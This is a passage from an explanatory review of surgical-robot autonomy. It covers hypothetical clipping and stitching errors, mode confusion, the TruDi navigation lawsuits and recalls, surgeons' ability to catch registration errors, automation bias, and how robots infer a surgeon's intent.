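The surgeon says so aloud. The assistant reaches for the dye and the scrub nurse puts the clips aside. Everyone in the room has updated their plan, but the robot has no microphone and nobody has entered the change, so its situation model still has clipping as the next step. Its software has labelled the visible tube "cystic duct" with 92% confidence.

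The surgeon then withdraws the dissecting instrument to make room for the dye tube. The surgeon means this as part of stopping, but the robot's software allows clipping to start once the instrument is clear of the duct, and that is the last condition left to meet. The clip applier moves in and closes on what turns out to be the common bile duct.

There were at least four chances to prevent or limit the injury:

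- When the surgeon decided to stop, a pause pedal would have carried the decision to the robot. It helps only if the surgeon remembers to press it, at a moment when the surgeon is busy with a difficult problem.
- Before moving, the robot could have asked for permission to clip. The surgeon would have refused, and the question itself would have revealed that the robot was following the old plan.
- While the clip applier was moving, the surgeon or assistant could have stopped it. They had a few seconds at most, and both were preparing the X-ray.
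- After the clip closed, the surgeon could still have removed it before cutting anything. A clip can crush the duct, but a cut through it usually needs major repair.

The robot's request for permission is the strongest of these protections because it doesn't depend on the surgeon noticing anything. It would be less effective if the robot asked before every small movement, since a surgeon who has approved forty harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it.

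### Goals that differ

Differing goals can injure a patient even when the surgeon's and robot's understandings otherwise match. Suppose the software in a bowel-stitching robot scores each plan by how evenly it spaces the stitches. The surgeon also wants even stitches, but cares more about putting them through healthy tissue. On most of the bowel, the two aims lead to the same stitch. But when the robot reaches a dusky patch with a poor blood supply, it places a stitch there to keep the spacing even. Two days later, the stitch pulls through the weak tissue, the bowel leaks, and the patient needs another operation.

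The robot may have measured the patch's colour correctly, but its scoring did not take colour into account. The surgeon can detect this mismatch only from the robot's choice of stitch, and so has to see the proposed stitch before the robot makes it. STAR partly allowed for this by having the operator choose between two spacing plans before the robot started. Designers can find other conflicts earlier by testing the robot on cases where a good score does not correspond to a good result for the patient.

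### A mode the surgeon has forgotten

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same command or situation. On a da Vinci, for example, pressing a foot pedal switches the hand controls from the instruments to the camera.

Research on forgotten modes comes from airliners. In the 1980s airlines introduced cockpits whose computers could fly most of a route. The human factors researcher Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots for NASA and found that they sometimes asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied the problem in detail in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). Mode confusion means losing track of which mode the machine is in. It leads to mode errors, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. An automation surprise happens when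 the machine does something its operator didn't expect, or fails to do something the operator expected.

A small misunderstanding of what an automated system is doing may be enough to cause a fatal accident. In 1992, an Airbus A320 descending towards Strasbourg hit a mountain, killing 87 people. French investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but they thought the crew probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that controlled vertical speed. In that mode, the same turn of the dial commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as fast as the crew intended. The display showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the speed.

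Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings argued in *Automation Surprises* (1997) that surprises are most likely when a machine acts without a new instruction, its user has an incomplete mental model of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. A robot under supervised autonomy acts without new instructions by design, but its makers and the hospital can still address the other two conditions through training and better displays.

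Suppose the arm holding the gallbladder has one mode in which it stays still and another in which it moves to keep a constant pull. The surgeon chose constant pull at the start of the operation and has since forgotten. When the surgeon cuts a band of scar tissue, the tension drops, and the arm moves back to restore it, stretching and tearing the cystic artery. No alarm sounds because the arm has worked as designed. A label in the camera view could have reminded the surgeon of the mode, and a limit on how far the arm may move at once could have prevented the tear.

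Robots that can change mode by themselves make the problem harder. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, interviewed 16 people who work with robots, two of whom had used a simulated search-and-rescue robot that could switch its own level of autonomy. These two operators had to notice each switch and judge whether it was right. One of them said that when an operator disagreed with the robot, the two could keep overriding each other, switching back and forth between manual and autonomous driving.

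### What each kind of gap leads to

Senaratne and colleagues used the interviews to compare the awareness a person has with the awareness the task requires at that moment. They found five kinds of gap, each with its own typical consequence. The gallbladder examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Gap in the person's awareness | Typical consequence | Example from the interviews | In the gallbladder operation |
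|---|---|---|---|
| **Late** | Delayed action | A drone lost track of its position, and its pilot was slow to realise it and take over | The surgeon notices the approaching clip applier only as its jaws start to close |
| **Lost** | Missed action | A trainee surgeon's instruments hit the robot's camera, because nothing showed where the camera's shaft was | The surgeon never notices that the arm has kept pulling |
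| **Inaccurate** | Faulty or unnecessary action | Operators took over a slow robot and forced it up a rocky slope, where it rolled over | The surgeon takes a pause for measurement to be a fault and moves the arm by hand |
| **Incomplete** | Confusion about whether to act | A drone flew backwards, and its pilot couldn't tell why until after the flight | The robot withdraws the clip applier without giving a reason, and the surgeon hesitates |
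| **Excessive** | Overload and fatigue | None of the interviewees gave a specific example | The surgeon follows every force reading and misses a small bleed |

Interviewees most often described delayed and faulty actions (11 of 16 for each), followed by missed actions (nine), confusion (eight) and unnecessary actions (five). These numbers count people who remembered an example, so they don't show how often each gap occurs. Fourteen interviewees worked in robotics research or engineering. Only the trainee surgeon worked with a surgical robot, a camera-holding arm used on a plastic model of the abdomen. The gaps could plausibly have the same consequences in surgery, but nobody has yet tested this there on any scale.

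All 16 agreed that the awareness they need changes during a task, so what a surgeon knows can stop being enough even if it hasn't changed. Looking away for ten seconds is harmless while the robot is only holding the gallbladder, but dangerous if the clip applier starts to move.

The framework covers only the human's understanding. In the abandoned-plan example, the surgeon knew the anatomy was unclear and knew the new plan. The only thing the surgeon didn't know was that the robot's model was outdated.

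### The TruDi navigation system

The most discussed reports of AI and injury in the operating room concern TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. It shows the surgeon on a screen where the tip of an instrument is inside the patient's head. The surgeon makes every movement by hand, so TruDi is not a robot. But a wrong position on its screen would mislead the surgeon about where the instrument is, much as a bad registration gives a robot a wrong estimate of position.

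Reuters investigated TruDi in a February 2026 article, which Tuoi Tre News carried as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The system had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since.

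At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to those reports. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one report, fluid from around the brain leaked from a patient's nose. In another, the surgeon mistakenly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after injury to a major artery.

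The same surgeon operated on both stroke patients, and both have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinus operation in June 2022 and alleges that TruDi misled the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, one of the main arteries to the brain. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If so, this is a clear case of inaccurate awareness, but a court order keeps the records confidential and Reuters could not review them. Donna Fernihough's carotid artery allegedly "blew" during her operation in May 2023. Her suit claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi.

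Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi, its AI and any alleged injury.

Ralph's case shows how hard it can be to find out what the AI did. Before suing, she asked a court to make Acclarent answer questions under oath about who supplied the AI and why the company had added it, as Bishop explains in *AI Litigation Update*. A trial judge granted the order in April 2024, but in June the Texas Court of Appeals directed the judge to withdraw it (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). According to Bishop, the appeals court found that her need for the testimony did not outweigh the burden. Ralph later sued in Dallas County.

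The latest news of both suits is from February 2026, when Reuters described them as ongoing. Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Fort Worth that month urged the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgical tools to resolve an evidence dispute themselves. The description fits Fernihough's case, which is before a federal court in that city. No court is known to have decided whether the AI contributed to either stroke.

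The rise from 8 reports to at least 100, roughly nine times as many a year, is a good reason to investigate. But the FDA doesn't confirm the reports, which often lack detail, and it sometimes receives several about one incident. The counts also don't include the number of operations, so if surgeons used TruDi far more often after 2021, reports would have risen even if the system was as safe as before. A report may show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong, and surgeons sometimes injured arteries in sinus operations long before the introduction of AI.

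TruDi's recalls suggest other ways the screen can be wrong. In September 2023, Acclarent told hospitals to stop using certain curettes (scraping instruments) with one version of the software because the screen displayed the tip in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) attributes this to a software design change and does not mention AI. It lists leaking brain fluid, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull as possible results. Another recall, from before TruDi had AI, covered three lots of suction instruments. A calibration problem made the system display the angle of the tip wrongly, according to Consumer Recalls USA's *Acclarent, Inc. recalls TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS070Z, 70 Degree Tip Angle*. RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) reports that Integra recalled 1,198 adapters in October 2025 because some combinations of parts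 could make the system less accurate than specified. To show that AI caused an injury, an investigator would have to rule out faults like these and surgeon error, and would need the system's log of that operation.

### What injury reports on surgical robots contain

The largest set of injury reports on surgical robots concerns the da Vinci, which the surgeon controls throughout. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) summarises an analysis of 10,624 reports that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013, over about 1.75 million operations. The reports include 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. From 2007 on, deaths and injuries together stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations. The rate was about twice as high in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology, which Keenan and colleagues attribute to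 harder operations and less practice with the robot.

Those figures have the same weaknesses as the TruDi counts, except that they come with an estimate of the number of operations. They also provide little evidence about divergence, because the reports mostly describe what the equipment did. The largest categories were pieces of broken or burnt instruments falling into the patient (14.7%) and electrical arcing (10.5%). Another 8.6% involved instruments that activated unintentionally. Either a surgeon pressing a pedal in the wrong mode or an electrical fault could cause such an event, and the category does not separate the two.

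Keenan and colleagues list a lawsuit that resembles the gallbladder example. A da Vinci arm allegedly moved spontaneously during a gallbladder removal and cut the patient's liver. The claim alleged both a malfunction and improper use, and it was settled for $700,000 with no verdict on either. If the arm moved by itself, the surgeon's and the robot's understandings had clearly diverged. If a forgotten hand control or pedal moved it, the case was a mode error. Most of the lawsuits they reviewed concerned human error rather than a faulty device, but such claims can include cases where the surgeon acted sensibly on wrong information from a screen.

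A man is suing in federal court in Mississippi over a robotic navigation and guidance system that he says malfunctioned and injured him. In July 2026 the judge dismissed some of his claims but let him amend the suit, according to Mealey's *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment* (2026).

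## Can a surgeon notice when the robot is wrong?

Supervised autonomy relies on a surgeon to catch the robot's mistakes before they injure the patient. Some mistakes, such as a stitch that misses the edge of the bowel, are easy to see. A registration error is harder to see because the only sign of it before the robot moves may be a small mismatch between two pictures. Most of the direct evidence on how well people notice such errors comes from experiments in which they judged a registration by eye.

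*Automated quality assurance of rigid brain CT/MR image registration* reports that in radiotherapy, many clinics still check image registrations mainly by eye, and that lack of time may limit how thoroughly staff do it.

### Judging an alignment from an X-ray

A group at Johns Hopkins University has studied how well people can check the alignment of a flat X-ray with a three-dimensional CT scan. Software calculates what an X-ray of the scanned bone would look like from various positions and searches for the position that best matches the real X-ray. It then draws the outline of the calculated image over the real one, and a person accepts or rejects the fit.

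An X-ray is a kind of shadow, so an error in a bone's distance from the X-ray source barely shows. Suppose a bone is 700 mm from the source. If the software places it 5 mm too far to the left, the outline is visibly off to one side. If the software places it 5 mm too far from the source, the outline shrinks by only about 0.7%. For a bone 100 mm across, each edge moves by about a third of a millimetre, which few people would notice. A second X-ray from the side would show the error much more clearly.

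In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery*, Cho, Grupp and colleagues (2023) tested 22 people on 12 pelvic X-rays with simulated registration errors of varying size. They compared three displays. The simplest showed only the outline of the scanned bone, another added circles around areas that might not match, and the third added arrows from the outline to places where it might fit better.

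With every display, people told larger errors from smaller ones better than chance. The circles and arrows helped, but they didn't make the check dependable. Accuracy was highest with the arrows (65.1%) when all the displays shared one cut-off for an acceptable error, and with the circles (70.4%) when each display had its own.

In *Misjudging the Machine*, Cho, Taylor and Unberath tracked the eyes of people using the same three displays. Participants who looked more often and for longer at the mismatched parts of the image judged the size of the error more accurately. How widely their gaze was spread over the image made no clear difference. The paper suggests that eye tracking could help predict when a person's judgement is unreliable. However, 12 of the 22 participants had to be excluded because the tracker failed, often because they changed position or wore glasses, as surgeons also do.

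A headset doesn't solve the problem either. In *The impact of visualization paradigms on the detectability of spatial misalignment*, Gu, Martin-Gomez and colleagues (2022) used a Microsoft HoloLens 2 to overlay a virtual copy of the shoulder socket on a model shoulder. Twelve people each judged 36 alignments, and the group was right 58.33% of the time. The virtual socket appeared as a wireframe, a silhouette or a heatmap whose colours showed the remaining registration error. Only the heatmap gave results significantly better than chance, but just one participant liked it best, while half preferred the wireframe. A hospital that chose a display based on its surgeons' preferences could easily choose one that was less effective for detecting misalignment.

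People might try harder in a real operation. *Feeling the Stakes*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues, tested this with 21 volunteers from a university, all trained in an office. Some then did the main task in the office and others in a mock operating room. They judged the alignment of a single vertebra in six X-rays, as if a needle were about to go into the bone. When a participant accepted an alignment in the mock operating room, a robot arm moved a needle towards a draped model, whereas in the office only a message appeared on the screen. The researchers analysed 18 people, nine in each setting, after excluding those whose answers about where they had been didn't match their group.

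People in the mock operating room clicked to see the overlay about twice as often as those in the office (11.0 times against 5.5), felt that their decisions mattered more, and reported a larger rise in workload. But they were right 73% of the time, against 70% in the office, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With nine people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but looking more often did not produce a large improvement, probably because some of the errors were too hard to see.

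How often people catch bad alignments is less certain than their overall accuracy. Cho and colleagues report a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 77% in the mock operating room, and 57% and 83% in the office, but they don't say which measure is the share of bad alignments that people rejected and which is the share of good ones that they accepted. People therefore missed either 30% or 23% of the bad alignments in the mock operating room, and either 43% or 17% in the office.

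The volunteers in the vertebra experiment were on average 24 years old, and those in the eye-tracking study had a background in imaging but not necessarily in surgery. Experienced surgeons may do better. The experiments also tested only how well people spot errors from one look at an overlay, without the other checks a surgeon can make.

### Does it help to have an AI check the alignment?

If people can't judge an alignment reliably, software might help. In 2025, researchers tested an AI model designed to assess this kind of registration. They compared the AI alone, people alone, people who saw the AI's predictions, and people who saw both the predictions and explanations of them.

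The AI alone was the most accurate. People who had its help did better than people on their own and found the work less demanding. The researchers also report that working with the AI improved both sensitivity and specificity compared with the standalone approaches. However, accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so if everyone judged the same images, people with the AI's help can't have beaten the AI alone on both while being less accurate overall. Letting people make the final decision lowered accuracy on average compared with using the AI alone, even though its predictions helped them.

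The explanations helped people feel that they understood the AI's predictions but made no significant difference to trust or workload. A surgeon who feels that a prediction makes sense may still be unable to tell when it is wrong, so that feeling is weak evidence that explanations make the surgeon's check safer.

Experiments in other fields show a similar pattern. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 of them in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, published in 2024. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but better than either alone when the person was better.

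Reviews of medical AI can look more encouraging because they make an easier comparison. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 76 of 87 studies that compared people alone with people helped by AI had positive results. This is compatible with Vaccaro and colleagues' findings, since a doctor with an AI can do better than an unaided doctor but worse than the AI alone. The review also found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects, and that frequent false alarms added to clinicians' work.

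These results don't justify letting the AI approve registrations by itself. The 2025 experiment measured performance on a set of test images, but during an operation the surgeon may know something that isn't on the X-ray, for example that an assistant has just leaned on the tracking frame.

### What happens when errors are rare

How useful a check is depends on how often the registration is wrong, as well as on the detection rate. In an example with invented numbers, the registration is wrong in 50 of 1,000 operations. The surgeon catches 70% of the wrong registrations but also rejects 10% of the 950 good ones.

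The surgeon catches 35 wrong registrations and misses 15. The surgeon also rejects 95 good ones, so only 35 of the 130 stops (27%) are justified.

In general, if *p* is the share of registrations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that the surgeon catches, and *f* the share of good ones that the surgeon rejects, then the share of stops that are justified is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

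If the robot's registration improves and the surgeon's skill stays the same, the numbers change as follows. The fractions are averages over many sets of 1,000 operations.

| Wrong registrations per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Good ones rejected | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 95 | 27% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 99 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 99.9 | 0.7% |

Patients are safer with the better robot because fewer errors get through, but almost every stop is now a false alarm. The team repeats fewer than three good registrations for each bad one it catches when 50 are wrong, but more than 140 when only one is wrong. Each repeat takes time and may require another X-ray, so the surgeon has a good reason to stop less often.

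Suppose that, with 10 wrong registrations per 1,000, the surgeon becomes more reluctant to stop, rejecting 2% of the good registrations but catching only half of the bad ones. Needless stops fall from 99 to about 20, while missed errors rise from three to five. The robot makes a fifth as many errors as it did at the start, but a third as many still reach the patient.

People miss rare things more often than common ones, at least in visual searches. *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 paper by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, reported an experiment in which people looked for tools in cluttered pictures, much as a baggage screener does. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Part of this may come from answering too fast. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed that people missed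 far fewer rare targets if they could correct an answer they had just given. A surgeon who has accepted a registration should therefore be able to withdraw that approval easily before the robot moves.

The hypothetical surgeon also raises fewer false alarms than the volunteers in the mock operating room, who rejected either 23% or 30% of the good alignments (it is unclear which figure applies). At those rates, if 50 of every 1,000 registrations were wrong, only about one in seven or eight stops would be justified.

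### Why watching is harder than doing

In the X-ray experiments, participants knew there would be errors and had only one thing to judge. A surgeon who supervises a robot may have to watch for an hour while nothing goes wrong and then notice a problem within seconds.

A surgeon who watches a robot cut no longer decides each movement, and can lose track of why the robot moves as it does. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in a 1995 experiment in which people chose driving routes with different amounts of help from a computer. When the computer failed, people who had left the decisions entirely to it took longer to decide for themselves. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was the change from active to passive thinking.

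People also check an automated system less when it seems dependable and they have other work to do. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed this in 1993 in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults, and they had to catch the faults it missed. They caught only about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. When their only task was to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all of the missed faults with either kind of system.

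This suggests a surgeon with no other task might supervise a robot quite well. But in the gallbladder operation, the surgeon dissects while the robot holds tissue and places clips, which is much more like flying the aircraft while watching the gauges.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, pooled 18 experiments in the largest combined analysis of such effects. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the machine went from helping people interpret information to choosing what to do. In surgery, an example is the change from a screen that highlights the cystic duct to a robot that selects the next clip position.

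Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning dispute how far this applies to professional work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they studied licensed operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant and did not find the expected trade-off. Trained operators who work in a team and know the plant well may keep track of it in ways volunteers in a simple simulation can't. Surgeons are also highly trained and work in teams, so the laboratory results may overstate the problem for them. But a robot can injure a patient in a second or two, while control-room staff often have longer to work out what has gone wrong.

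#### Automation bias

Even a surgeon who is paying attention may accept a wrong answer because it comes from a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of one's own checks and judgement. It can make people miss a problem because no alarm went off, or do something harmful because the system recommended it.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists went from 82% to 46%, so experience gave only some protection.

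Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed research on automation bias in 2012 and calculated that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. If people working alone would get 20% of cases wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. This harm is hard to see in an average, because the aid also prevents errors when it is right. A surgeon could make better decisions overall with an AI and still be more likely to make a mistake in the few cases where the AI is wrong.

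#### Taking back control

After noticing an error, the surgeon still has to work out what is wrong, decide what to do, and stop the robot or take over its instruments.

Most of the measurements come from automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies in 2019. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond, with wide variation between studies. They took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or another device. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported that drivers in a simulator took from about 2 to 26 seconds when nothing was urgent.

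A surgeon holding a dissecting instrument is in some ways like a driver holding a phone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the clip applier is 30 mm from the wrong duct and moving toward it at 10 mm per second. It would arrive in three seconds, and an average driver would take almost all of that time to respond.

Taking over from a surgical robot is easier in one respect than taking over from a self-driving car. A driver has to keep steering a moving car, while a surgeon can often stop the robot and then think. But stopping isn't always safe. If the robot is pressing on a bleeding vessel, the surgeon needs to know that before making it let go.

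### Surgeons supervising a real surgical robot

No known published experiment has measured how often surgeons notice an autonomous surgical robot's errors or how quickly they react. The 2026 mini-review by Cho and colleagues finds that researchers have done far more to make surgical robots capable than to study how people can check them.

Most studies of surgeons working with semi-autonomous robots have not tested whether the surgeon notices the robot's mistakes. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) lists experiments in which a robot moved the camera or held tissue taut for a surgeon. These experiments measured outcomes such as completion time, workload, comfort and confidence. In one, with ten users, automatic camera control cut the time for a task by about 25% and reduced workload. This shows that the robot helps when it works properly. To find out whether a surgeon would notice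 a failure, researchers would have to introduce errors at unpredictable moments and count how many the surgeon caught.

Work on live tissue doesn't show how often surgeons overlook a robot's errors. STAR's operators corrected stitches that had missed, but a count of those corrections leaves out any errors the operators didn't notice.

Eye tracking gives some indirect evidence. In an experiment on a task modelled on keyhole surgery, people who watched the task moved their eyes about 600 milliseconds later than people who performed it, in 96.3% of its steps. Someone doing the task knows where the instrument will go next and can look there in advance, while a watcher has to wait for a clue. In 600 milliseconds, a robot's instrument moving at 20 mm per second would travel 12 mm. However, the task in the experiment was manual, and a surgeon who knows a robot's plan might look ahead sooner.

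People watching robotic surgery also look at somewhat different places than the person operating. *Data-centric Design of Learning-based Surgical Gaze Perception Models in Multi-Task Simulation* (2026) used the eye movements of people watching simulated robotic surgery to train software that predicts where an operator will look. The software predicted a substantial part of where operators looked, but did worse than software trained on the operators' own eye movements. Designers therefore can't assume that a supervising surgeon will see a warning placed where an operating surgeon would look.

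*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) argues that constant monitoring puts a large burden on supervisors, because they have to predict accurately what the robot will do next. It proposes instead that the robot request help when it is uncertain. This helps with errors the robot can detect, but not with errors it makes when its estimated uncertainty is low.

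Keeping the surgeon physically involved may be better. Cho and colleagues describe a spinal drilling system in which the surgeon and the robot share control. It shows the surgeon the planned path, gives feedback through touch, and models where the surgeon is looking. The system outperformed both full human control and full robot control, although that comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the surgeon noticing errors.

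Experience with a robot also affects when people step in. In a non-surgical study, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot moving through an area with obstacles and could redirect it by setting new points on its route. Novices stepped in early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot ran into trouble. Experts then guided it away from the problem more effectively, whereas novices and intermediates often chose poor points that sent it on detours.

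Waiting makes sense when a robot can bump into an obstacle and recover. In surgery, the first visible sign of trouble may be a clip on the wrong duct, so an expert who has learned to let the robot correct its own small errors may wait too long. A novice who stops the robot early would avoid that injury but might choose a worse position for the clip. Surgeons probably need to practise both when to stop the robot and where to place the clip, on a simulator with unannounced errors.

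## What must the robot know about the surgeon?

A robot that works beside a surgeon also needs to estimate what the surgeon is doing and is about to do. In the abandoned-plan example, the robot misread the withdrawal of the dissecting instrument as a sign that clipping could start.

Engineers have tried to give the robot this knowledge using the movements of the surgeon's instruments, the camera picture, the surgeon's eyes and voice, and bodily signs of strain.

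### What the robot can sense

Instrument tracking is the simplest method. On a teleoperated robot, sensors in the joints record where each instrument tip is, how fast it is moving and how far its jaws are open. When the surgeon holds ordinary keyhole instruments, software usually has to find the tips in the camera picture. The robot infers from the tips' positions where the surgeon is working. A simple camera robot, for example, keeps the midpoint between the two tips in the centre of the screen. This fails when the surgeon moves an instrument without starting work somewhere else. If the surgeon swings one aside to free a thread, the camera swings too.

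Gesture recognition uses similar measurements to infer what the surgeon is doing with the instruments. In *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to classify the last three seconds of movement as one of four parts of a stitch: positioning the needle, pushing it through the tissue, pulling it out, or passing it to the other instrument. A fifth label covers everything else. They trained the network on recordings of one very experienced user, and it was right 81% of the time on recordings of that user that weren't used in training. Its accuracy fell to about 66% when nine other people stitched with it live.

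Phase recognition tracks the operation over minutes instead of seconds, usually from the camera picture alone. The standard test is Cholec80, a set of 80 videos of gallbladder removals. The model in *Shifted Window Temporal Transformer for YOLO-Guided Phase Recognition in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Surgery* (2026) labelled 92% of the test images correctly. But more than three-quarters of those images came from the two long dissection phases, and only 6% came from clipping and cutting, the phase that matters most to the gallbladder robot. The model correctly labelled 93% of the clipping images, but 16% of the images it labelled as clipping belonged to another phase. A robot could probably avoid some of these errors by waiting until the same label had lasted several seconds before trusting it.

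Accuracy also falls when the software moves to another hospital. *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows* (2026) reports 87% to 93% accuracy for prostate removals within each of three hospitals, but substantially lower accuracy when the researchers used one hospital's model at another.

A robot can recognise a surgeon's movement correctly and still miss its purpose. *Surg-R1* (2026) presents a surgical AI model that was right 81% of the time on Cholec80 but only 50% of the time on videos of gastric bypass. In that operation, a surgeon closes a stapler both to make a small pouch from the stomach and to join it to the bowel, so the same action belongs to two phases. The paper also shows how general-purpose AI models mislabel dissection as retraction, because the most obvious thing in the image is an instrument pulling on tissue.

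An eye tracker records where on the screen the surgeon is looking. A robot can use this to infer what the surgeon is attending to, sometimes before the hands move. But people also look at things they mean to avoid. A surgeon who stares at the common bile duct is probably trying to stay away from it. Trackers can also lose the eyes, as happened with more than half of the participants in the X-ray alignment experiment.

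Speech is the most direct evidence of what the surgeon wants. A microphone picks up the words, and software turns them into a command or a change of plan. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* warns that operating rooms are noisy and that spoken commands can leave out the non-verbal cues surgeons give without thinking. The surgeon also talks to other people, so "stop" may be meant for a human assistant.

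Heart rate, pupil size, muscle tension and brain activity all change with mental effort. A robot could use them to infer that the surgeon is too busy for a question or a handover of control. However, these measures don't show why they changed. Unexpected bleeding, an awkward posture or a hot gown could each make the surgeon's heart race, and the robot should respond differently to each.

### Thirty-two robotic assistants

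*Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, a 2025 review by Jacinto Colan and colleagues at Nagoya University, is the broadest survey of robots that use such signals to help a surgeon. Colan's team searched for papers published since 2015, assessed 96 in full and kept 32. They excluded 41 because those papers reported nothing about the people who used the robot.

In 22 of the 32 studies, the robot moved the camera. In the other ten, it pulled on tissue, handled needles or other objects, or sucked away blood. Seventeen studies used the da Vinci Research Kit, a version of the da Vinci that researchers can program. None of the studies tested the robot on a living patient or animal. About 62% used artificial models, and the rest were split evenly between computer simulations and tissue outside a living body. The review's tables list no robot that adjusted its help to the surgeon's heart rate, brain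 activity or other bodily signs. Many of the studies measured workload, but with a questionnaire after the task, too late for the robot to use the results.

Users mostly benefited, finishing sooner, reporting less workload and feeling more comfortable. One robot that took over part of the needle handling cut suturing time by 20%. In a bladder reconstruction on tissue outside the body, an automatic camera didn't make the procedure faster, but the instruments spent less time out of view, and less experienced surgeons gained the most. Another robot recognised 80% of the surgeon's gestures while helping with stitches, and the work took about as long as with a human assistant. These were mostly small experiments on tasks the robots had been built for.

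The most common difficulty, which Colan and colleagues identified in 20 studies, was matching the robot's behaviour to a particular surgeon's preferences. Surgeons differ in training, experience and approach, so a camera position that suits one may annoy another, even if the robot has recognised the phase correctly. As one camera robot learned from experience with its surgeon, operations on the model became shorter and ratings of its camera work improved. But according to the review, such methods often need a lot of tuning or a long adaptation period for each user, which would be a problem in a hospital where a dozen surgeons share a robot.

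Fourteen studies had difficulty with procedural awareness, the review's term for understanding the surgical workflow and its context. Early robots followed simple rules, while later ones recognise gestures or phases and adjust their help accordingly. Many still rely on a prewritten model of the procedure, which may not cover unexpected events or unusual ways of operating.

### Cameras that change with the task

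*Toward human-out-of-the-loop endoscope navigation based on context awareness* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) presents a camera that changes how it tracks according to the phase it recognises, so that da Vinci surgeons do not have to switch between controlling the instruments and the camera. In the ten-user experiment mentioned earlier, this camera cut the time for a ring-transfer task by about 25%. Users were also faster with it than with a semi-automatic camera that they switched by pedal.

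In *GRACE*, Pasini, Mariani and colleagues built a camera that responds to individual gestures. It stays still while the surgeon reaches for the needle. As the surgeon positions the needle, the camera mainly follows the right-hand instrument, and it zooms out if the two instruments move apart. When the needle goes into the tissue, the camera moves in close and holds still. It then follows the left-hand instrument as the surgeon pulls the thread through.

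Ten people without medical training each sewed a row of 11 stitches six times: twice with a foot pedal to move the camera, twice with a camera that constantly followed the instruments, and twice with GRACE. The network identified the gesture correctly 84% of the time, without having trained on the movements of the person it was helping. GRACE cut the median time by 18.9 seconds (8.1%) compared with constant following, and by 65.1 seconds (21.1%) compared with the pedal. It also caused less motion sickness than constant following (0.8 against 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 5).

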